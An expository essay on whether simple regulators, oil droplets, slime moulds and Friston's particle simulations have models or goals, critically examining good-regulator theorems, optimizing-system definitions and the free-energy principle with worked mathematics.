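Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that virtually any system can be described as reducing prediction error, so we learn little about governors by describing them this way. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent, acting to control what it observes of the governor. They regard the predictive model as an observer's description and a useful mathematical tool, and they doubt that it explains much about cognition.

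*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on related work, distinguishes *being* a model from *having* one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment, but it does not have a model that it uses to make inferences. The commentary suggests that we may be justified in saying a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions. The third tank meets this standard. If its device stores the drain's coefficient, correcting that number should bring the level back to 12, and it does.

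### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that successful control requires a model. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The events $S$ include the flight of the bird and the movement of the gun, the events $R$ happen in the hunter's brain, and together they determine the outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

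$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k),$$

is as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

An optimal regulator, meaning one that minimises the entropy of the outcomes, must produce a single outcome for each state of the system. Suppose that in one state it sometimes made a response that led to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that led to $z_2$. Making the response with the more common outcome slightly more often, and the other slightly less often, would make the outcomes less varied and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. If several responses to a state produce the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state, which is a mapping $h: S \to R$.

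In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping, which need not resemble the system in any interesting way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the mapping could assign the same response to every state. For instance, a steam valve welded shut always produces the same outcome, a stopped engine. The outcome's entropy is zero, so the valve is a perfect regulator and, by this definition, a model of the engine.

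The welded valve also shows that the theorem has little to do with goals. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, but low entropy only means the outcome is predictable. If the only outcomes are "hit" and "miss", a hunter who always misses has an outcome entropy of zero.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of these limits. They noted that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, though these would be "unnecessarily complex", and that with so many definitions of a model available, it might seem that "one could make practically any assertion one likes". They still concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. That conclusion goes well beyond what a fixed response to each state can support.

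They also thought that control by error, which Watt's governor uses, was primitive because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in her brain makes her muscles and liver generate more heat, but cold air on her skin triggers a similar response before her blood has cooled. Similarly, a governor that sensed the load directly could adjust the valve before the speed changed. It would need the right valve position for each load, and would have a better claim to contain a model of the engine.

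### A doorstop with beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator, not just the simplest ones. They assume discrete time and no randomness. At each step, a regulator in state $x$ acts on an environment in state $y$ and receives a sensory signal, and the regulator and environment move to new states. An observer chooses a set $G$ of good pairs $(x, y)$, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator is good if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the pair never leaves once inside.

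The observer can then define

$$B(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in R\}, \qquad N(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in G\}.$$

When the regulator is in state $x$, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states in $B(x)$. $N(x)$ is the set of environmental states that satisfy its goal. Since the pair never leaves $R$, the regulator's beliefs remain true as it acts and receives new signals. They change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would, allowing for some forgetting. Since $R$ lies inside $G$, the regulator also always believes that its goal is satisfied. The theorem states that a regulator is good, in the sense above, exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

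The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues and eliminates suspects. Many systems fall somewhere in between.

The fixed tap of the plain tank is like the doorstop. Once the water level is between 11 and 13, it stays there, so if we choose those levels as the good ones, we can interpret the tap as believing that the level is in that range and wanting it to stay there. If we choose 9 to 14 instead, the tap acquires a different goal, although nothing about it has changed. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer supplies the goal. Their theorem therefore shows when we can attribute a model and a goal to a system, but it cannot show that any part of the system represents that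 goal.

### Agents that can take on many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They consider an agent that receives its goal as an instruction. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent can observe it fully. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

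Under these assumptions, anyone who knows how the agent would act under each goal can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one given state to another. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n = 51$, and about 0.05 when $n = 201$.

The method offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose it must try the same action in the same state a hundred times, and can aim either for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$. If the action succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a competent agent will aim for more than $r$ when $r$ is 5 and for at most $r$ when $r$ is 60. The value of $r$ at which it switches, near 30, can be used to estimate the probability. An agent that could not distinguish likely from unlikely transitions would choose badly and fail too often.

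Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of the goals the agents could handle, even though the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

The result does not extend to agents that only have to get the next step right. Such an agent can know which action is best without knowing how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not contain any information about the probabilities. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows only that their choices contain the information in a world model, not that they use the model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that cannot observe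 everything.

This is much better evidence for a model than a fixed response to each state is, but it does not apply to Watt's governor, which has one job and cannot take instructions to do another. The argument also assumes that the agent has goals, since every choice in it is a response to a goal that somebody has supplied.

Richens and colleagues point out that planning works out behaviour from a goal and a model of the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model. Their own method infers the model from behaviour and a goal. Someone watching an unfamiliar organism has only its behaviour, so they must assume something about how its surroundings respond to it before inferring what it is trying to do.

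## How oil droplets and slime moulds find their way through mazes

When a rat runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, most people infer that it wanted the cheese. Oil droplets and slime moulds can also solve mazes, and their mechanisms are simple enough to test that inference.

### A droplet that moves towards acid

In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010), working in Bartosz Grzybowski's laboratory at Northwestern University, showed that an oil droplet can cross a maze to reach a source of acid at the exit. The journalist Barras (2010) describes the experiment in *'Intelligent' oil droplet navigates chemical maze*. The team flooded a maze about two centimetres on each side with strongly alkaline potassium hydroxide solution and put a lump of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. About 40 seconds later they placed a droplet about a millimetre wide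 at the entrance. It was made of mineral oil or the solvent dichloromethane, mixed with red dye and a fatty acid.

Each droplet took about a minute to reach the gel. Neatorama's *humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010) describes a droplet that went the wrong way twice and corrected itself. Dichloromethane droplets moved faster than mineral oil ones but made more wrong turns, according to Chemistry World's *Molecules replace mice in mazes*.

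The droplet moves because of differences in surface tension, the force that pulls a liquid's surface together. In alkaline water, the fatty acid's molecules lose a hydrogen ion, which makes them lower the surface tension. Near the gel, acid gives the ion back and the tension stays higher. *Marangoni Flow Driven Maze Solving* (Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues, 2017) explains that the droplet is driven towards the acid because the tension differs between the side facing the acid and the side facing away.

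Differences in the acid gradient can explain why moving towards acid also means taking a short route. Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014), in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, modelled a closely related experiment by assuming that the chemicals had diffused through the maze and settled into a steady pattern. If a corridor of length $L$ joins two points whose concentrations differ by $\Delta c$, the concentration changes along it at a rate of $\Delta c/L$. If two corridors join the same fork and exit, one twice as long as the other, the longer one has a gradient half as steep. A dead end has no gradient to follow, because nothing can flow through the closed end and the concentration evens out. A droplet at the fork is therefore pulled more strongly into the shorter corridor, without measuring either one.

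The steady pattern is an idealisation. Diffusion alone would take hours to carry acid two centimetres, so currents in the liquid presumably carry much of it. Even so, the acid spreads through the maze ahead of the droplet, and the droplet only has to respond to the water touching it.

In the 2014 experiment, Suzuno and colleagues used grains of dye instead of a droplet. They put the fatty acid in the water and sprinkled the dye at the entrance. The difference in surface tension moved the water's surface towards the acid, carrying the grains with it. The dye marked the shortest path within about ten seconds and the longer paths after about a minute. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would presumably have classed the droplet as active and the dye as passive, because the droplet makes its own current and the dye does not. Yet both reach the acid because the maze already contains a gradient that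 leads there.

The experimenters supplied the maze, the alkaline solution, the fatty acid and, most importantly, the acidic gel at the exit. No part of the droplet represents the exit. If the experimenters had put the gel in a dead end, the droplet would presumably have gone there instead.

### Leaving a maze with nothing at the exit

*Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which the exit was unmarked. The droplets, about four millimetres wide, release a polymer and move away from wherever it is concentrated. The polymer builds up in dead ends and disperses where a corridor leads to open water, so a droplet at a junction is repelled more strongly from the dead end. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare this to a bat's echolocation.

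They released 60 droplets into a maze with 17 junctions. On average, the droplets took the right branch at the first attempt about 80 per cent of the time and left the maze after just over five minutes. If each junction were an independent trial, only about one droplet in 44 would get all 17 right, since $0.8^{17} \approx 0.023$. So the droplets must usually have recovered from their mistakes.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this autonomous decision-making. The droplet is autonomous in that no external source guides it, but it moves towards the exit only because its own polymer thins out there. A large closed chamber might attract it just as well until the polymer built up there.

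### What the slime mould did

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as a single giant cell, a yellow network of tubes that can cover several square centimetres. It has no nervous system. In *Intelligence*, Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000) filled a maze with pieces of the slime mould, which merged into one organism, and put blocks of food at two points.

The mould withdrew from the dead ends first and then thinned out along most of the remaining routes. After about eight hours, a single thick tube usually joined the two blocks. The route divided in two places. In one, the alternatives were about 41 and 33 millimetres long, and the mould always used the shorter one. In the other, they were about 44 and 45 millimetres long, and the mould used each about equally often. A tube's path varies slightly within its corridor, enough to mask a difference of one millimetre.

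The mould already filled the maze, so it found the route by withdrawing from the other routes rather than by exploring as a rat would.

### Why the shorter tube wins

In *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007) proposed a simple explanation for how the mould finds its way. Fluid flows back and forth through the mould's tubes, which widen when they carry a lot of it and shrink when they carry little.

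Let $D_i$ be the conductivity of tube $i$, meaning how easily fluid passes through it, and let $L_i$ be its length. If the pressure differs by $\Delta$ between its ends, the flow through it is $Q_i = D_i\Delta/L_i$. The conductivity changes according to

$$\dot D_i = |Q_i| - D_i.$$

Now suppose that two tubes, of lengths 1 and 2, join the same two food sources, and that one unit of fluid flows between the sources in total. The pressure difference is the same for both tubes, so

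$$Q_1 = D_1\Delta, \qquad Q_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}D_2\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{D_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}D_2}.$$

Dividing each tube's rate of change by its conductivity gives $\dot D_1/D_1 = \Delta - 1$ and $\dot D_2/D_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta - 1$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{D_1}{D_2} = \frac{\Delta}{2} > 0.$$

The short tube therefore always grows relative to the long one. Adding the two rates of change gives $\dot D = 1 - D$ for the total $D = D_1 + D_2$, so $D$ tends to 1. Since $\Delta$ is never less than $1/D$, the logarithm of $D_1/D_2$ eventually grows at a rate of at least about a half. The ratio therefore increases without bound, so $D_1$ tends to 1 and $D_2$ to 0.

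This happens even if the short tube starts with a much lower conductivity. With $D_1 = 0.1$ and $D_2 = 0.9$, the short tube widens because its flow, about 0.18, is more than its conductivity, while the long tube narrows because its flow, about 0.82, is less than its conductivity. The two conductivities become equal after about 2.8 units of time, where one unit is the time an unused tube takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its initial conductivity. Each tube responds only to its own flow, so no part of the mould needs to compare the two lengths. Length affects the outcome because the same pressure pushes more fluid through a shorter tube.

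Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011), in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, proved that the same rule works in every network. If there is a unique shortest path and every tube starts with some conductivity, however small, then the tubes on that path tend to a conductivity of 1 and all the others to 0. Their proof relies on a quantity that keeps falling until the network stops changing, much as friction keeps reducing the energy of a ball in a bowl. For the two tubes, it is

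$$V = \frac{D_1 + 2D_2}{D_1 + D_2} + (D_1 + D_2 - 1)^2.$$

The first term is the average length of the tubes, weighted by conductivity. In the example above, it falls from 1.9 to 1. Bonifaci and colleagues found $V$ through analysis, simulations and guesswork, and its value is not available to any tube, although one could say that the network is trying to minimise it.

The proof applies to the model, and real moulds are less reliable. Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues (2008), in *Failure to the shortest path decision of an adaptive transport network*, report that *Physarum* sometimes fails to find the shortest path, for example when two tubes directly join the same pair of points. Bonifaci and colleagues note that the biological literature also suggests a growth rule that replaces $|Q|$ with $Q^\gamma/(1+Q^\gamma)$, and they leave open whether the model always finds the shortest path under that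 rule.

An example with two tubes shows that the shorter one does not always survive. Take $\gamma = 2$ and suppose the long tube carries nearly all the flow. Its conductivity settles at 1/2, which makes the pressure difference 4. A short tube with a tiny conductivity $\varepsilon$ then carries a flow of $4\varepsilon$. It grows at a rate of less than $16\varepsilon^2$ and decays at a rate of $\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/16, it dies out and only the long tube remains. Under this rule, the result depends on where the mould is thick at the start.

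Whether the mould *computes* a shortest path is a separate question. *Two Results on Slime Mold Computations* (2017) shows that the linear rule can solve a much wider class of optimisation problems. But *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* (2020) says that such equations capture at best part of the mould's behaviour. It also accepts a definition of computing under which the mould itself does not compute.

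### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Alex Flint proposes a definition that covers all these cases without mentioning minds or computation. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. The system includes everything involved, which for the droplet means the maze, the solution and the gel as well.

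| | Target | Basin | Recovers from | What would change the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball at the bottom | Ball anywhere on the inside | A push | Reshaping the bowl |
| Oil droplet | Droplet at the gel | Droplet anywhere the acid's gradient reaches | A wrong turn | Moving the gel |
| Slime mould | One tube along the shortest route | Mould in every corridor, thick or thin | Uneven thickness at the start | Moving the food |

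Flint accepts that the definition makes a ball in a bowl an optimizing system. This invites the objection that the definition is too broad to tell us which systems have purposes, but Flint points out that it does exclude some things. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back water that has escaped. A satellite nudged out of its orbit does not return to it. Billiard balls bouncing around a table come to rest somewhere, but moving one of them changes where they all end up.

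The billiard balls are a doubtful example, however. If the target is "every ball at rest", the table reaches it from almost any starting point and returns to it after a disturbance. Flint excludes the table only because he has a particular arrangement of the balls in mind. As with the set of good states in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, much depends on what the observer counts as the target.

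Requiring recovery also adds less than it seems to, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point from which it would reach the target anyway. The remaining concept is close to the ordinary notion of an attractor, as Flint acknowledges.

His better answer is that optimization comes in degrees. If someone puts a barrier in the valley, a ball will stop behind it, but a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The robot makes the system robust against more kinds of disturbance. By this measure the mould probably does better than the droplet, because a living mould can crawl into an empty corridor and put out new tubes. The tube model cannot do this, because a tube with zero conductivity stays at zero.

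Flint also asks whether a microscopic change could give a system a different target. Altering a few memory cells, for example, could make the robot push the ball uphill instead. This is close to asking whether the system represents a goal. Neither the droplet nor the mould is known to have a part that could be altered in this way to send it to a different exit. The easy way to change either one's destination is to move something in the maze.

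So the objection works against anyone who uses Flint's definition as a test of purpose, but Flint does not offer it as a test. He counts a tree as an optimizing system but denies that it is a goal-directed agent.

### What the mould has to lose

Flint's definition does not distinguish targets that matter to a system from those that do not. A droplet stuck in a dead end is still a droplet, and it gains nothing by reaching the gel, so getting stuck is at most a failure to do what Grzybowski's team hoped it would do. Mayr would call the droplet's movement teleomatic, since it follows from surface tension and diffusion alone.

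A slime mould's tubes carry nutrients around its body, and it starves if it loses its connection to food for long enough. It can therefore fail whether or not anyone is watching. But it does not need the *shortest* route to food. It still gets its oats if it settles on the 45-millimetre corridor, although the experimenters' puzzle is to find the 44-millimetre one.

The tube model leaves out hunger. Its equations fix the flow between the food sources at one unit, and the mould cannot die. Their explanation of how the mould finds a short path works equally well whether or not failure would harm the mould.

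## Markov blankets and free energy in a simulated soup of particles

The neuroscientist Karl Friston asks what a thing has to do to stay in one piece, a question that the slime mould's tube equations leave out. His *Life as we know it* (2013) argues that almost any collection of parts that affect only their neighbours will come to contain something that seems to hold itself together and to infer what is happening outside it. He supports this with what he calls a heuristic proof and with a simulation of a "primordial soup".

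### The soup and its particles

The soup contains 128 particles that move on a flat surface. Each has three quantities that represent its chemical or electrical condition and vary chaotically. Particles affect one another only when they are less than one unit of distance apart. At very short range they repel each other strongly. Farther apart within that range, particles in a similar condition attract each other and particles in different conditions repel each other. Friction slows them down, and a pull towards the centre keeps them from drifting away. Friston chose a third of the particles at random and prevented them from affecting the chemistry of the others.

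With most settings, the particles flew apart, fell back and, after about 1,000 simulated seconds, formed a cluster that kept moving. With other settings, they behaved like a gas, formed something like a crystal, or kept colliding violently.

### How Friston found a blanket

The term "Markov blanket" comes from the study of networks of causes and effects. In such a network, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the values of everything in the blanket, we learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the network. The blanket includes the other causes because they become informative once we know the effect. If the lawn is wet, for example, finding out that the sprinkler was on makes it less likely that it rained, even though sprinklers don't affect the weather.

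Friston made a table $A$ in which $A_{ij} = 1$ if particle $j$ had affected particle $i$ at any time in the last 256 seconds. Let $\chi$ be a list with a 1 for each internal particle and a 0 for every other. The blanket then consists of all the non-internal particles with a non-zero entry in

$$(A + A^T + A^TA)\chi.$$

Here $A\chi$ picks out the particles that the internal ones affect, $A^T\chi$ those that affect the internal ones, and $A^TA\chi$ the other particles that affect the same ones as the internal particles do. Suppose five particles are in a row and each affects its neighbours. If only particle 1 is internal, particle 2 is in the blanket because it and particle 1 affect each other, and particle 3 is in the blanket because it also affects particle 2. Particles 4 and 5 are external.

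To choose the internal particles, Friston gave each particle a score that was high if it had many links to other high-scoring particles, and took the top eight. That left 82 external particles and 38 in the blanket. He then divided the blanket into *sensory* particles, which external particles affect, and *active* particles, which they do not. The outside therefore influences the inside through the sensory particles, and the inside influences the outside through the active ones.

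The internal particles lay close together with the blanket around them, as expected when only neighbours interact. The active particles seemed to prop up the sensory ones, which reminded Friston of how a cell's internal skeleton supports its membrane.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that the choice of eight internal particles is arbitrary and that the method always finds exactly one blanket. The method also recalculates the blanket at each moment, so the blanket's members change over time. If the links among the eight internal particles weakened while those among eight others strengthened, all the internal particles could be replaced at once. The method would still identify one continuing blanket, but it provides no basis for treating the old and new blankets as the same thing.

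This matters because Friston wants to show that something keeps *itself* going. He says a candle flame has no Markov blanket because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. The blanket in his simulation changes more slowly, but he does not say how much it could change and still be the same blanket.

### Whether the inside tracked the outside

If the internal particles carry information about the outside, their chemistry should help predict how external particles move. Friston summarised the internal chemistry over the last 512 seconds as 32 patterns and, for each external particle, looked for the combination that best predicted its movement. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements played backwards, which should destroy any real connection. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than the most predictable particle in the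 control.

Friston put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.00052. He treated the highest control value as a fixed threshold that each particle had a 1 in 82 chance of passing. But that threshold is the highest of 82 chance values and could easily have been low. If the real and control values had all come independently from the same distribution, the five highest of the 164 would all be real about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence for tracking is therefore much weaker than Friston's figure suggests, especially since the external particles also affect one another.

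The most predictable particle was also the furthest from the inside, and the internal chemistry began to change before that particle made its largest movement. Friston compares this to Christiaan Huygens's seventeenth-century pendulum clocks, which fell into step because they hung from the same beam. Each clock then carries information about the other without any inference. Friston acknowledges that the internal states might be causing the external movements instead of predicting them.

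In a final test, Friston prevented the internal, active or sensory particles, one group at a time, from affecting their neighbours' chemistry. An undamaged cluster held together for the next 512 seconds, while each damaged one fell apart. He took this as evidence of autopoiesis, the way living things produce and maintain themselves. The test shows that the cluster depends on its own activity. But the particles attract each other only when their chemistry is similar, so blocking their influence on each other's chemistry was likely to weaken the attraction. Unlike a cell, the cluster also doesn't make its own parts, since the soup contains the same 128 particles throughout.

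### From noise to surprisal

The simulation was meant to illustrate the free-energy principle, which holds that we can describe any system with a Markov blanket as inferring the causes of its sensory states by lowering a quantity called variational free energy. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sets out the argument step by step.

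The argument begins with a system whose state $x$ changes partly by rule and partly at random:

$$\dot x = f(x) + \omega.$$

The rule $f$ is called the flow, and $\omega$ is noise. For example, suppose that a body's temperature $T$ returns towards 37 degrees at a rate $k$ whenever something disturbs it:

$$\dot T = -k(T - 37) + \omega.$$

Over a long time, the fraction of time the body spends at each temperature settles. These fractions make up the steady-state density $p(T)$, here a bell curve centred on 37. Millidge and colleagues note that the free-energy principle simply assumes that the system has a steady-state density and concerns how such a system must behave.

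The surprisal of a state is $\mathfrak I(x) = -\ln p(x)$, which is high for rare states. If the body's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, the surprisal is about 5.6 higher at 38 degrees than at 37, and about 22 higher at 39.

In the steady state, the flow towards 37 has to balance the spreading effect of the noise. The flow carries probability past any given temperature at a rate $fp$. If $\Gamma$ is the strength of the noise, the noise carries probability back from common temperatures to rarer ones at a rate $\Gamma\,dp/dT$. Setting the two equal gives

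$$f = \Gamma\,\frac{d\ln p}{dT} = -\Gamma\,\frac{d\mathfrak I}{dT}.$$

The flow therefore always leads towards lower surprisal. This is simply because the flow leads to the temperatures where the body spends most of its time, although lowering surprisal sounds like a goal.

With more than one variable, probability can also go round in circles without building up anywhere. If the noise and the circulation are the same everywhere, the flow is

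$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\nabla\mathfrak I(x).$$

The part with $\Gamma$ leads directly towards more probable states, and the part with $Q$ circulates among equally probable ones. Take two variables with $\mathfrak I = \tfrac12(x^2 + y^2)$, apart from a constant, and noise of strength 1. One possible flow is

$$f_x = -x + qy, \qquad f_y = -y - qx.$$

The terms $-x$ and $-y$ move the system towards the centre, while the terms with $q$ move it around the centre. This circulation changes the surprisal at a rate of $x(qy) + y(-qx) = 0$, so $q$ doesn't affect the share of time the system spends in each state. Friston compares the combined flow to a winding path up a mountain, where height stands for probability.

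### What the blanket adds

Now divide the variables into external states $\eta$, internal states $\mu$ and blanket states $b$, which include both the sensory and the active ones. They satisfy the blanket condition if

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Given the blanket states, the internal and external states are statistically independent. This is a condition on the steady-state density, whereas Friston's table recorded which particles affected which. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply to critics, accepts that a blanket in the network of causes need not be a blanket in the steady-state density, and three coupled variables are enough to show the difference.

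When the condition holds, we can write

$$\ln p(\eta, b, \mu) = \ln p(\eta \mid b) + \ln p(\mu \mid b) + \ln p(b).$$

Only $\ln p(\mu \mid b)$ depends on the internal states. Leaving circulation aside, their flow is therefore $\Gamma$ times the slope of $\ln p(\mu \mid b)$, so they move towards the internal state most likely given the blanket. Averaging over the external states, Friston finds that the active states flow towards more probable combinations of $b$ and $\mu$.

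The next step connects the inside to the outside. Imagine an animal whose skin temperature is its blanket and whose only internal state is a nerve signal that makes its muscles produce heat. When its skin is one degree colder than usual, the signal is on average two units above its normal level, and the air is on average five degrees colder than usual. If these relationships are proportional, a signal $\mu$ units above normal corresponds to air that is $2.5\mu$ degrees colder than usual. This gives a map from internal to external states,

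$$\sigma(\mu) = -2.5\mu,$$

where $\sigma(\mu)$ is the expected difference between the air temperature and its usual value. Anyone who knows the map can use the nerve signal as a thermometer for the air.

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) claims that a map from internal to external states must exist because each blanket state has one most likely internal state and one most likely external state. This is not enough, because if the nerve signal stayed the same however cold the skin became, a single signal would have to correspond to every air temperature. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) adds the missing condition that two blanket states with the same expected internal state must also have the same expected external state.

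### Free energy as surprisal plus a divergence

We can also associate each internal state with a probability distribution over external states, $q_\mu(\eta)$. In the example, it is a bell curve centred on $\sigma(\mu)$. Variational free energy is

$$F(b, \mu) = -\ln p(b, \mu) + D\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big].$$

The divergence $D$ measures how far $q_\mu$ is from the actual distribution of external states given the blanket. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal. This free energy comes from statistics, and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that it is not the free energy of physics.

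Suppose the animal's skin is one degree colder than usual, so the air is probably five degrees colder than usual, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The divergence is the square of the difference between their centres, divided by 8. If the nerve signal is one unit above normal, $q_\mu$ is centred on 2.5 degrees colder than usual, and the divergence is about 0.78. As the signal rises to two units, the divergence falls to zero. The surprisal also falls, because two units is the most likely signal for skin at that temperature.

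Proponents describe this as inference, in which the animal's "belief" about the air becomes more accurate. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) uses "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, and says that the systems it describes "look as if" they estimate the causes of their observations.

The words "as if" are needed here because free energy gives us another way to describe the movement but is not an additional force causing it. The flow would raise the signal to two units anyway. The divergence falls at the same time because we chose the map $\sigma$ to match each expected internal state with the corresponding external one.

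Some machines really do calculate free energy. The same quantity can also be written as

$$F = \int q_\mu(\eta)\,\big[-\ln p(\eta, b, \mu)\big]\,d\eta - H(q_\mu),$$

where $H$ is entropy. This is useful because a computer can often estimate $F$ when the surprisal itself would be too hard to work out. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, proposes building robots, such as footballers, that use free energy to perceive, plan and move. A robot of this kind would store a distribution $q$ and adjust it. Nothing in the derivation requires the animal to do so.

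### A body at 37 degrees and a stone at 15

Goals enter the theory when its proponents treat probable states as preferred ones. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) interpret a system's most likely paths as its preferred ones and treat the surprisal of its sensory states as something to be minimised. On this view, a body prefers 37 degrees because it is nearly always close to that temperature.

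Now consider a stone lying where the air averages 15 degrees. Its temperature obeys

$$\dot T = -k(T - 15) + \omega,$$

which is the body's equation with a different number. The stone therefore "prefers" 15 degrees. If its surface acts as its blanket, we can also say that the inside of the stone has beliefs about the air. In fact, the temperature inside a stone is a better guide to the weather than the temperature inside a mammal, which barely changes.

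If we move both to a place where the air averages 5 degrees, the stone cools to 5, which becomes its new "preferred" temperature, while the body burns more food and stays at 37. As with the two water tanks, we have to change the conditions to see which system is regulating anything, because a steady-state density for temperature in one place does not distinguish them.

Friston considered this problem in 2013. He suggested that living things might have blankets whose states vary unusually little, but observed that a petrified stone also varies little. He added that living things move among their possible states while returning to a limited number of them, perhaps because of the circulating part of the flow. Requiring circulation would exclude the stone, at least in the simple equation above, but not heated oil, whose convection cells Millidge and colleagues give as an example of a steady state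 that needs a constant supply of energy.

It is also doubtful that living things prefer whatever is probable. Someone with chronic back pain is usually in pain but would rather not be. If we calculate an animal's steady-state density over a thousand years, its most probable state is being dead. Friston accepts that real organisms have a steady state only over a limited period, but then someone has to choose that period.

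The 2022 version of the theory avoids this difficulty by using the probabilities of whole paths, so it does not need to assume a steady state. However, an animal's most probable path may not lead to what it is trying to achieve. Most sea turtle hatchlings, for example, die long before they are old enough to lay eggs, so a hatchling's most probable path ends in an early death. Considering only the paths of turtles that survive would mean deciding in advance that survival is what matters.

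Friston originally argued that living things must minimise free energy because otherwise they would cease to exist. In 2013 he called this argument "somewhat tautological" and reversed it to say that anything that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy. Ramstead and colleagues likewise deny that the principle describes what things really are. If so, it is not a problem for the principle that it applies to stones. But then fitting the description is not enough to make something an agent, and proponents need another way to distinguish agents from everything else.

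### Planning and "strange" particles

In 2018, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and their colleagues distinguished "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference. Two of Huygens's clocks on a beam show mere active inference, because each responds to the other's present movements. An adaptive system has a model of what would happen if it acted in different ways and uses it to choose what to do. A mouse that avoids a field because a cat might be there would be adaptive in this sense.

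In 2022, Friston and colleagues also distinguished "ordinary" particles, whose active states affect their internal states directly, from "strange" particles, whose active states do so only through the sensory states. The internal states of a strange particle therefore have to infer what the particle is doing, much as someone reaching for a light switch in the dark feels where her hand is. According to the theory, strange particles look as if they choose actions with low *expected* free energy, which is expected cost minus expected information gain. They can therefore appear curious as well as cautious, since an action may be worth taking for what it reveals.

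If these connections alone make a particle strange, the category seems too broad. A thermostat's heater affects the thermostat only by warming the air around its thermometer, so a thermostat appears to be a strange particle. The same is true of a homing torpedo if its rudder affects the guidance system only by changing the sound that reaches it. Friston and colleagues say only that strange particles "may be apt" for describing sentient behaviour, which leaves room for further conditions.

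In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of behaviour. *Reactive* behaviour includes reflexes and keeping a variable at a set point. *Sentient* behaviour depends on predicting what the system will sense if it acts. *Intentional* behaviour also aims at a particular end state. They suggest that a thermostat is merely reactive, that insects might be sentient and that mammals might be intentional. "Sentient" is a technical term here and does not imply feelings.

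In this model, a sentient system chooses action $u$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-G(u)}$, where $G$ is expected free energy, written here as risk plus ambiguity. Risk measures how far the expected sensations are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how little those sensations would reveal about the world. An intentional system uses $e^{-G(u)-H(u)}$ instead, where $H$ penalises actions that make the intended end state harder to reach. The model finds these actions by working backwards from the end state to the present.

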